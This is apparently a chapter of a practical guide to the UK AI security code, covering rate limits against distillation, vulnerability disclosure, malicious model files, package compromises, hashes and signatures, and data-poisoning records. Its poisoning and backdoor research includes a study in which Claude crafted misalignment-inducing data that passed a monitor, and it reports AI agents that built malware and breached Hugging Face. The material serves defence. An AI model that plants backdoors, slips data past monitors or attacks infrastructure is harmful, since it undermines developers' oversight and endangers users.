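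Reports from 2026 describe attackers using this weakness. In February, Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 667 per account in total. Under the illustrative limit, each account could have finished its share in a day.

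A later campaign was larger. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators about some 25,000 fake accounts, which it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. They produced over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Over those 45 days, the average is

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day.

Some accounts were surely much busier, and others may have lasted only a few days before Anthropic banned them. But a limit of 1,000 a day would have barely affected a campaign with this average. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report. The attackers also used stolen API keys, which is a good reason for the council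 to list its own key and replace it regularly.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and identified them largely from its own records. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, though they may have relied partly on evidence from the American AI companies. For 6.2, how the copying was done matters more than who did it. The agencies describe attackers who spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch routes when one provider blocks access.

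Anthropic also uses detection tools that search for thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and for accounts that act together. In DeepSeek's case, the signs included shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for the account types that attackers abused most, shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud providers, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Attackers make this work difficult. For example, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

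The fraud company sells to a handful of banks under contract, so nobody can open 25,000 accounts, but a single bank might send it two million payments a day. A limit of 1,000 queries would block nearly all of them, and 100,000 extraction queries would make up only 5% of one day's traffic. The company can instead set a separate limit for each login. An analyst who checks payments by hand may need only 200 queries a day, and at that rate a thief with the analyst's password would need 500 days to make 100,000.

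For the bank's main connection, the company can compare the payments it scored with the fraud labels the bank later sends back. Made-up payments never get a label, so a rise in unlabelled payments would stand out. The company could also return a risk band instead of an exact score, which would give an attacker less information per query. Banks may object because they could no longer fine-tune their thresholds.

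The council should also limit how many messages each person can send its chatbot, even though it sells no API. Sotiropoulos points out that an attacker can otherwise use a chatbot to reach the model behind it indirectly. Residents don't log in, so the council might have to count messages by network address and allow more from addresses that many people share, such as a library's.

### A disclosure policy for AI flaws

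Outsiders may be the first to find flaws that these measures miss. Provision 6.4 requires Developers and System Operators to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how to report a security flaw and what will happen next. Sotiropoulos recommends including timelines for acknowledging and resolving reports, but considers a contact address and a promise to respond within 48 hours enough for a small organisation. The council can start from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, and the fraud company from the international standard ISO/IEC 29147.

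He doesn't say whether a bypassed safeguard counts as a vulnerability, which is probably the first thing to settle in an AI policy. If a resident gets the council's planning chatbot to write a rude poem about the mayor, that is embarrassing but hardly a security flaw. It clearly is one if the same trick makes the chatbot reveal another resident's appointment. The council could define a vulnerability as anything that lets a person see or do what the written requirements forbid, and send other complaints to the team that maintains the prompt. A frontier laboratory should use a broader definition, because if it relies on a safeguard to keep dangerous instructions from the public, anyone who gets round that safeguard has defeated a security control.

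The policy also has to allow for intermittent flaws. Suppose an injection works in 5% of attempts. A council employee who tries it five times has only a 23% chance of seeing it work, and may wrongly close the report. For a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the employee needs 59 attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. Under the policy, the council should therefore ask reporters for the exact text, the date, and the number of attempts and successes.

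Researchers need to know what testing the organisation permits. Someone who sends the fraud detector thousands of slightly altered payments to test how easily it can be evaded looks just like someone copying the model. The company could offer a test account with invented data and its own query limit, and promise not to take legal action against people who stay within the rules. Without that promise, a careful researcher may decide not to report what they find.

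Many reports to the council will concern the supplier's model, which the council can't repair. The council's policy should say that it will pass these reports to the supplier, and whether it will name the reporter. In the meantime, the council can remove a permission or switch off a tool.

Deadlines are the hardest part to write, because some flaws, such as prompt injection, may never have a complete patch. If the council promised to "resolve" every report within 90 days, it would have to either break its promise or close reports it hadn't fixed. It would do better to promise a decision by a set date, with "reduced but not fixed" as one possible outcome, and to let the researcher publish after that.

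## Suppliers, third-party models and file integrity (Principle 7)

Many flaws that outsiders report will be in parts the organisation didn't make. The fraud company downloaded its base model from a public repository and trains it with software packages that strangers maintain. The council has no copy of its chatbot's model, because the supplier runs it. Principle 7 and several provisions of other principles govern how organisations choose and check these parts.

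Provision 7.1 requires Developers and System Operators to follow secure software supply chain processes, but doesn't name any. Provision 2.4 is more specific, and requires anyone who uses an external component to carry out a risk assessment and due diligence in line with their existing software development processes, and to cover risks specific to AI. A company can therefore extend the checks it already makes on code packages to cover those risks.

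### Taking in the base model

The riskiest moment comes early, when an engineer finds a promising model, downloads it to a work laptop and loads it to see how well it scores. Loading a malicious file can be enough to give an attacker the engineer's passwords, so the first checks have to come before anyone runs the model. A workable order, based mostly on Sotiropoulos's suggestions, is:

1. Record the publisher, version, licence and documentation, and confirm that the company has approved the source.
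2. Download the files to an isolated machine that holds no payment data or passwords.
3. Compare the files' hashes with the publisher's, and scan for code that would run on loading.
4. Assess AI-specific risks such as backdoors and evasion, and test the model on the company's own cases (which 7.3 also requires).
5. Copy the approved files to an internal store, stop live systems from loading models from anywhere else, and set an alert for changes or security notices from the publisher.

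The internal store also protects the company if the publisher later replaces or deletes the file.

### When the documentation is missing

In Sotiropoulos's harder version of this example, the company finds a fraud model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't provide more details. Under 7.2, a System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model shall be able to justify the decision in writing. DSIT's example of a justification is that no other supplier exists. The company's reason is weaker, since other models are available and it wants this one because it expects fewer false alarms to win customers.

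Because 7.2 doesn't define what counts as a good reason, an assessor should look closely at the comparison with other models. In an illustrative test of 100,000 payments, 200 are fraudulent. A documented model flags 1,000 payments, catching 160 frauds and raising 840 false alarms. The undocumented model flags 500, catching 120 frauds and raising 380 false alarms. But it misses 80 frauds, compared with 40 for the documented model, and a justification that mentions only false alarms would leave out the extra missed frauds.

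Provision 7.2.1 then requires a risk assessment and mitigating controls. In Sotiropoulos's example, the company scans the file, tests the model against evasion and checks legal compliance. It also monitors the model closely, tries it first on low-risk cases and, if it can find them, hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing. Starting with low-risk cases should expose a model that performs poorly. It is much less likely to expose a backdoor, because an attacker can wait until the model scores large payments before using the trigger.

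System Operators shall also share the documentation with End-users in an accessible way (7.2.2). The company would explain its choice to the fraud analysts in the first rollout and ask them to report odd results. It should send them the documentation directly instead of publishing it, because the documentation names a model that thieves could download and practise on.

Only System Operators have to write the justification, although 7.2.1 also applies to Developers. If the company sold the detector as a file for banks to run themselves, the banks would have to write the justification, and they could do so only if the company told them where the model came from.

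DSIT doesn't say how much documentation is enough. On a strict reading, provision 7.2 covers the council's chatbot too, because commercial providers rarely document their training data fully. Sotiropoulos applies it to a chatbot whose API has limited documentation. A page explaining the choice would take little work, so the council might as well write one.

### Why loading a model can run code

Loading a model can be dangerous because of its file format, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Many models use pickle, a Python module that serialises an object by saving it as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Python follows these instructions in order as it loads the file, and they can include calls to functions, including ones that run commands on the computer.

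In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Loading either one would connect the victim's computer to an attacker's server and let the attacker control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had flagged neither, probably for two reasons. The attacker compressed the files in an unusual format, and Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, while these files broke off shortly after the malicious part.

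ReversingLabs tested this by making a pickle file that creates a small text file, then inserting one stray instruction just before the end. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the pickle file, but by then it had already created the text file.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and improved Picklescan. But the models had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, judging by screenshots described in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. They may have done little harm, since the usual loading function couldn't open the compressed files and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial run. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes other model files on Hugging Face that run system commands when someone loads them.

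Picklescan's more basic weakness is that it also relies on a list of known dangerous functions. Researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, found functions that weren't on the list but can run code, and an attacker needs only one of them.

### What safer formats change

The safetensors format stores the weights without any instructions to run. The fraud company should prefer this format, and if a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can convert it on the isolated machine. The safetensors loader also rejects a file unless the weights fill it exactly, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). This leaves no room for a hidden program at the end of the file.

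GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, does leave room for extra data, because the software ignores anything after the weights. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

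The main attacker added a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files. Days after uploading them, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the hidden program. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. A second attacker used chat templates to give AI agents hidden instructions whenever a user typed a trigger phrase.

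*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five models, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another source of models, on 28 November. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the scan flagged about one in 45,000. That rate is reassuring for someone who picks a model at random, but the scan could have missed models that use techniques it doesn't check for.

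Safetensors doesn't protect against code in the files that accompany the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run before any weights loaded if the user had turned on "trust_remote_code". An AI agent had built the model, tested it on its own machine and accidentally uploaded its own passwords. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

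Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that counterfeit copies of the language model Qwen2 mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network at all.

| Where the attack hides | Does safetensors stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | Yes | Converting the file on an isolated machine |
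| Extra data after the weights | Yes | Rebuilding a GGUF file without the extra data |
| Chat template | No | Comparing it with the original publisher's template |
| Python code supplied with the model | No | Leaving "trust_remote_code" off, or reading the code first |
| Backdoor in the weights | No | Testing, which may miss it |

### Compromised software packages

Attackers can also reach an AI system through its ordinary software. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers, and the council's chatbot could easily depend on a package like it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index that most Python programmers install packages from. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys.

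Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a break-in five days earlier at Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy in their release process, which is probably how the attackers got in.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company discovered the malware. A plugin in a code editor had installed LiteLLM without anyone at FutureSearch choosing that version. The malware ran every time Python started, but it also started Python, so copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer. An engineer investigated and found that the new version had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code.

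Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but warns anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours. Users would be wise to go by the longest period. Three days later, attackers did the same to the Telnyx package, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

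PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. It recommends a lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of every package, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing anything new. Either measure would have protected users from both attacks, provided that any versions they had locked were clean. A three-day wait would not have protected users from the pickle models that stayed on Hugging Face for months.

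Waiting can also delay urgent patches. Sotiropoulos suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities in a chatbot's components within 48 hours, which a three-day wait would make impossible. PyPI's solution is to exempt security fixes from the wait, and some update tools do this by default. The council should adopt the same exception and have a person check that each fix is genuine.

### Checking a file with a hash

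Under 8.1.2, Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. Sotiropoulos suggests SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 64 characters when written with 0–9 and a–f. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

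Suppose a bank wants to run the detector on its own servers. The file name and hashes here are illustrative.

1. The fraud company runs SHA-256 on the finished file, `detector.safetensors`, and gets a hash that begins 7b3e91c4.
2. It publishes all 64 characters on its customer website and puts the file on a separate download server.
3. The bank downloads the file and runs `sha256sum detector.safetensors`.
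4. A script compares the result with the published hash. If every character matches, the bank installs the file. If the result begins c05a1f7e, the bank leaves the file unopened and calls the company.

Checking only the first eight characters of a file's hash isn't safe. They have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so an attacker's computer can keep changing unused parts of a malicious file until the first eight characters of its hash match those of the genuine file.

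The company should hash every file in the model's folder. In a safetensors model, the chat template is usually a separate file, so an attacker can rewrite it without changing the hash of the weights.

Sotiropoulos marks 8.1.2 as not applicable to a chatbot that uses a provider's API. The council receives no file to hash, so it has to trust the provider about which model is answering.

### What a signature adds

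If the company published the hash beside the file, an attacker who took over the download page could replace both, and the malicious file would pass the bank's check. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reports that an AI agent breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a model repository, in July 2026. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face*, reports that the attack came through a malicious dataset. The breach doesn't mean the attacker altered any models, but a buyer shouldn't rely on one site for both the file and the hash.

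Sotiropoulos recommends that publishers of open models put each model's hash on the model hub, their own website and their code repository. An attacker then has to change all three to fool someone who compares them, but most people will probably check only one.

A digital signature gives stronger protection than a hash alone. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. It hashes the file and uses the private key to sign the hash. The bank hashes its copy and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. An attacker who controls the download page can replace the file and the hash, but can't create a valid signature without the private key.

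The bank still needs the right public key, and checking the signature doesn't protect it if the key comes from the page the attacker controls. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) after the attack. It recommends taking its key from one fixed entry in its source code history. Altering that entry would change its identifier.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. It lists the hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the whole list, so the signature covers the template and configuration as well as the weights. It is unclear how many publishers use the tool, so the fraud company can't count on finding a signature. The company can still record the hashes of the files it approved and check the files against them each time it loads the model.

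Signing moves much of the risk to the private key. If the company keeps the key in the same system that releases its models, someone who breaks into that system can sign malicious files. PyPI recommends short-lived credentials that work only from the project's normal release process, and a signed statement, called an attestation, that a package came through that process. The malicious LiteLLM versions bypassed the normal process, so a missing attestation could have been a warning sign to users who checked.

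Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the developer trained the model honestly. A developer who plants a backdoor can hash and sign the result, and both checks will succeed. With ordinary software, a buyer can sometimes compare a release with its source code, as LiteLLM's maintainers did to show that nobody had tampered with their earlier releases. A model's weights have no readable source to compare against, and repeating the training would need the original data and a lot of computing power. The fraud company therefore has to rely on the developer's records and its own tests, and both can miss a backdoor.

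### What a small buyer can ask

When an organisation works with an external provider, it shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider adheres to the code (2.7). Where an outside party is responsible for AI security risks, System Operators should also obtain assurance that the party can handle them (3.3). Sotiropoulos advises organisations to ask cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the code. A small organisation can send a short self-assessment checklist. If the provider has no evidence, the organisation can read the provider's documentation, judge whether the provider follows the code and write down the findings.

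The council will probably do the last of these. Large model providers generally publish security certificates, audit summaries, data-handling terms and reports on how their models performed in tests, but none of these documents follows the code's provisions one by one. Without an official test of compliance, a letter in which the provider states that it complies with the UK code would be less useful than a specific answer to a question such as how long it keeps residents' questions.

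| What the council needs to know | Where to look | What may remain unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider manage its own security well? | ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 audit report | Whether the certificate or audit covers the service the council buys |
| Does it keep residents' questions or train on them? | Contract and data-handling terms | Whether the provider follows its own terms |
| How well does the model resist prompt injection? | The model's published test report | How it behaves with the council's documents and tools |
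| Can the council stay on one version of the model? | API documentation | How much notice the provider gives before withdrawing it |
| How soon will the provider report a breach? | Contract | Whether a manipulated model counts as a breach |

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how an organisation manages information security. It doesn't show that the model resists hidden instructions, so the council can't use it to answer the third question.

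A large provider is unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire for one council. The council will do better to read the public documents first and then send the few questions they leave open. Several councils could send the same questions together, or ask a reseller or public purchasing body to put them in a shared contract.

If the provider still won't answer, the council should assume the less favourable answer and design for it. For example, if it can't find out how long the provider keeps questions, the council's software can remove names and phone numbers before sending anything to the model.

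## Records and checks of training data, models and prompts (Principle 8)

Buyers have to rely on a developer's records of how it trained a model, and Principle 8 sets out what those records should contain. Related provisions in other principles require an audit trail (2.3) and checks on the data itself (5.4.1).

### Tracing a poisoned source

Provision 8.2 requires Developers to document how they obtained training data from public sources, where it came from and how the model uses it. DSIT's reason is that Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A Developer who hears of an attack months later can use these records to work out whether the poisoned data reached its models, but the records don't prevent poisoning.

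Suppose the fraud company downloads a public register of established online shops every Monday and uses it to train its detector to recognise ordinary purchases. (The register, dates and versions are illustrative.) On 15 June, the register's maintainers announce that on 19 March they removed fake shops that someone had added on 5 March. The company searches its collection log and finds two downloads between those dates, on 9 and 16 March. It then looks up which models were trained on either copy.

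| Model version | Training date | Started from | Copy of the register | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6 March | Open base model | 2 March | No |
| 4.1 | 20 March | Version 4.0 | 16 March | Yes |
| 4.2 | 10 April | Version 4.1 | 6 April | Yes, through version 4.1 |
| 5.0 | 8 May | Open base model | 4 May | Not by the register itself |

The company trained version 4.2 from version 4.1's weights, so version 4.2 may still carry what 4.1 learned from the fake shops. This is easy to miss because version 4.2 used a clean copy of the register.

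Version 5.0 started again from the open base model, but it isn't completely safe either. Versions 4.1 and 4.2 scored live payments for about seven weeks. If they passed payments to the fake shops and nobody disputed those payments, the banks labelled them as legitimate, and some of those labels may be in version 5.0's training set. The company should check that set for the fake shops before it tells the banks that 5.0 is clean.

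This search relies on the date of collection, which 8.2 does not require and only 8.2.1 recommends. Without dates, the company would have to suspect every version since it first used the register.

Provision 8.2 also doesn't cover data that isn't public, which makes up most of the detector's training data. Fraudsters can poison the banks' payment records too, so the company should log each bank's batches in the same way. Sotiropoulos recommends recording the supplier's contact details and a link to the documentation for any dataset a company buys.

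An assessor can test the log with an invented report that names a source and two dates, then ask which model versions are affected. If only an engineer who has since left could answer, the log isn't good enough.

### When a page changes after someone lists it

The minimum record in 8.2.1 is the source of the data, such as a web address, and the date and time the Developer obtained it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how this record can fall short. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years later. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names lapse, and anyone can then buy those names and put different images at the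 same addresses.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 to control at least 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, one with about 400 million images and the other with about 750 million. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such old lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of the smaller dataset. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. They found no evidence of a real attack of this kind.

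If a Developer's log contains an address on one of these domains, the date the Developer downloaded the image is more useful than the date the maintainer listed it. The content may have changed between the two dates, and an investigator can compare the download date with the date the domain changed owners. Visiting the address now may not show what the Developer received, because the page may have changed again.

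Adding a hash of the content to the record identifies the exact file that arrived. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each image when listing it, a downloader can reject any image that has changed since. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues told their maintainers about the problem. A hash that the Developer computes on downloading can't reveal whether the file was swapped earlier, but it lets the Developer check later whether a file identified as poisoned is in its training set.

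Rejecting every changed file can discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62% of the available images, although most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize and re-encode images. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft images to fool them.

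Hashes don't help if the maintainer's own copy is poisoned. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles at regular intervals, and a malicious edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers reverse it on the website minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could have got edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, assuming nobody blocked the attacker's accounts. Everyone who downloaded that snapshot would receive the same poisoned file, with a matching hash.

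The log should also record both the date of a snapshot and the date it was downloaded. If a Developer downloads the June snapshot in August and logs only August, a search for data from June will miss it.

Keeping the file is simpler when the source is small. The shop register might take up a few megabytes, so the fraud company can store every copy it downloads and search them for the fake shops directly. A Developer that trains on billions of web pages may not have the storage, or the legal right, to keep copies of them.

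### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few bad pages in a huge dataset can affect a model trained on it. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

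The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each setting three times, which produced 72 models in total.

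The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger models may be easier to poison, because their developers collect text from more places where an attacker can plant documents.

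Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. There, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Printing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action might need more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors they planted in initial training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. All the models were language models, so the figure of 250 is more relevant to the council's supplier than to a fraud detector that reads payment records.

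Even so, the result counts against relying on spot checks. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read *n* documents chosen at random. The chance that they see at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250 / 100,000,000)ⁿ.

For 10,000 documents, that is about 2.5%. They would have to read about 1.2 million to reach 95%. An automated filter can scan every document, but it has to be able to detect the poisoned ones.

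### Checking data before training

Provision 5.4.1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when designing the model. How much each party has to do depends on what data it can access. The council can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can check the planning documents before the chatbot can search them. Each bank can check its own fraud labels better than the fraud company can, because the bank knows why it applied them.

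The simplest checks look at one record at a time, for example to see whether an amount is a number or the same payment appears twice. They catch mistakes and crude attacks. They would not catch the fraudsters who make undisputed £19.99 payments at three in the morning, because each of those is a genuine payment with a plausible label. The company has to compare whole batches. If previous batches contained about 40 such payments and the new one contains 900, mostly from recently opened accounts, someone should investigate before training starts. (These figures are illustrative.)

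The company can also train two trial models, one with the new batch and one without, and test both on known frauds. If the model trained with the batch misses more frauds, the company has reason to hold the batch back. This test works only if the known frauds include the kind the attacker wants to hide.

Organisations shall repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. If bank analysts correct the detector's scores and the company trains on the corrections, an attacker who has taken over one analyst's account can poison the model by submitting false corrections. The company should therefore record which account made each correction and limit how much any one account can contribute.

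### Data that passes the checks

Two studies from late 2026 show that data can look harmless and still damage a model. In the first, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

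The researchers deliberately made the game favour the attacker. An outside attacker would rarely get unlimited tries at a company's private filter, and Anthropic uses the monitor as one of several defences. The practical lesson is to limit attackers' chances to practise against a filter. If the fraud company told all its data suppliers exactly which records it rejected and why, a dishonest supplier could adjust the next batch until it passed.

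The second study, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. This casts doubt on checking each dataset separately.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these answers, never replied in German to ordinary questions. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

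Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression model. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the number task, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the poisoned data only fixes the sum:

*a* + *b* = 1.

Training then tends to attribute the German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the task without the name or the German, so they add the constraint *a* = 0, which leaves *b* = 1 and makes the name the trigger.

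The effect also appeared with a harmful trait and in a small image classifier, where adding clean images raised the rate at which a trigger caused errors from 9.8% to 60.5%. But the language models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Adding unrelated data did not create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a backdoor, but they added the clean data after the model had learned it. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data from the start, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

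This could matter for the fraud company, because every new batch of payments has the same format as the old ones. A batch that does no harm when tried alone could do harm in the full training set. The company should therefore test the model trained on the final mixture, and repeat the test whenever it adds data, even if the new data is clean. This goes slightly further than Provision 5.4.1, which names only feedback and continuous learning as reasons to repeat the checks.

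Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, and the company may learn what triggers it only from a later report. The company will then need to know exactly which datasets it combined for each version, so the log should record each mixture as well as the separate sources.

### The audit trail and the documentation

Provision 2.3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that covers the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts, for use in preparing data, security auditing and incident response. Sotiropoulos recommends logging these operations automatically. For critical systems with compliance obligations, he suggests write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering an entry afterwards.

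For a chatbot that searches documents, he recommends logging the search terms and the identifiers of the documents retrieved. Suppose a resident complains in May that the chatbot told them in February that a scheme had approval. The council looks up the conversation, uses the logged identifiers to find the three documents behind the answer, and discovers a hidden line in one of them. It can then search for every other conversation that used the same document and contact those residents if it has their details.

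Residents type names and addresses into their questions, and the council may have to delete these details, which write-once storage prevents. The council could keep the text of conversations in ordinary storage with a deletion date, and put only document identifiers, version numbers and times in the write-once log.

Provision 8.1 adds an audit trail of the system's design and post-deployment maintenance plans. Sotiropoulos suggests using architecture decision records, which are short notes that state a decision and the reasons for it. For example, if the fraud company chooses exact scores over risk bands, the note should record the trade-off the company accepted. An engineer who reconsiders the choice two years later can then see what the company knew at the time.

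Under 8.1.1, the documentation should include security-relevant information. The table uses illustrative entries to show what useful documentation might look like for the fraud detector.

| Information listed in 8.1.1 | Entry for version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data, including feedback | Labelled payments from four banks, January 2024 to April 2026; shop register, copy of 4 May; analysts' corrections |
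| Intended scope and limitations | Scores personal card payments and transfers; not tested on business accounts |
| Guardrails | Returns an error instead of a score if a required field is missing |
| Retention time | Scored payments for 13 months; collection log for as long as any bank uses the model, plus two years |
| Suggested review frequency | Every three months, and after any change to a bank's threshold |
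| Potential failure modes | May miss a theft split into many small payments; unreliable for types of payment introduced after April 2026 |

DSIT doesn't explain what "retention time" refers to. It makes sense to set separate periods for the data and the records about it, since a company may have to delete payment data while a model trained on it is still in use. If the company deletes the collection log too, it can no longer investigate a report that the data was poisoned.

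Banks can act most directly on the failure modes. An entry such as "the model may make errors" formally meets the recommendation, but a bank can't act on it. If the entry names split payments instead, the bank knows which fixed rule it needs.

### A log of prompt changes

The system prompt needs similar care, because a one-sentence change takes seconds and can affect every answer. Under 8.3, Developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. This is a recommendation, but 2.3 requires an audit trail that includes prompts.

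Sotiropoulos suggests recording, for example, the date, the user's identity and a description of the change. He also recommends an alert when someone edits a prompt that contains safeguards. The council would benefit from a fuller entry, such as this illustrative one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 24 November 2026, 10:42 |
| Item | System prompt, version 13 to version 14 |
| Changed by | Digital team, user 07 |
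| Approved by | Planning team, user 02 |
| Exact change | Added: "State an application's status only if it comes from the public register." |
| Reason | Chatbot quoted an old status from a 2024 report; ticket 318 |
| Model in use | Supplier's September release |
| Test result | 233 of 240 questions correct, up from 229 |
| Hash of the new prompt | Begins 5c20e7b1 |

The exact change matters more than the description, since someone could describe the removal of a safeguard as "minor wording". The entry also names the model release because the same prompt can produce different answers with a different model. If the supplier updates the model, the council should log that as a change even if the prompt is unchanged. Software should write the log entry automatically, and people who can edit the prompt should not have permission to edit the log.

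In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and circumvented the existing review process.

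The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also attributed an earlier incident, in February, to an unauthorised change. Grok briefly censored certain sources in that incident, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

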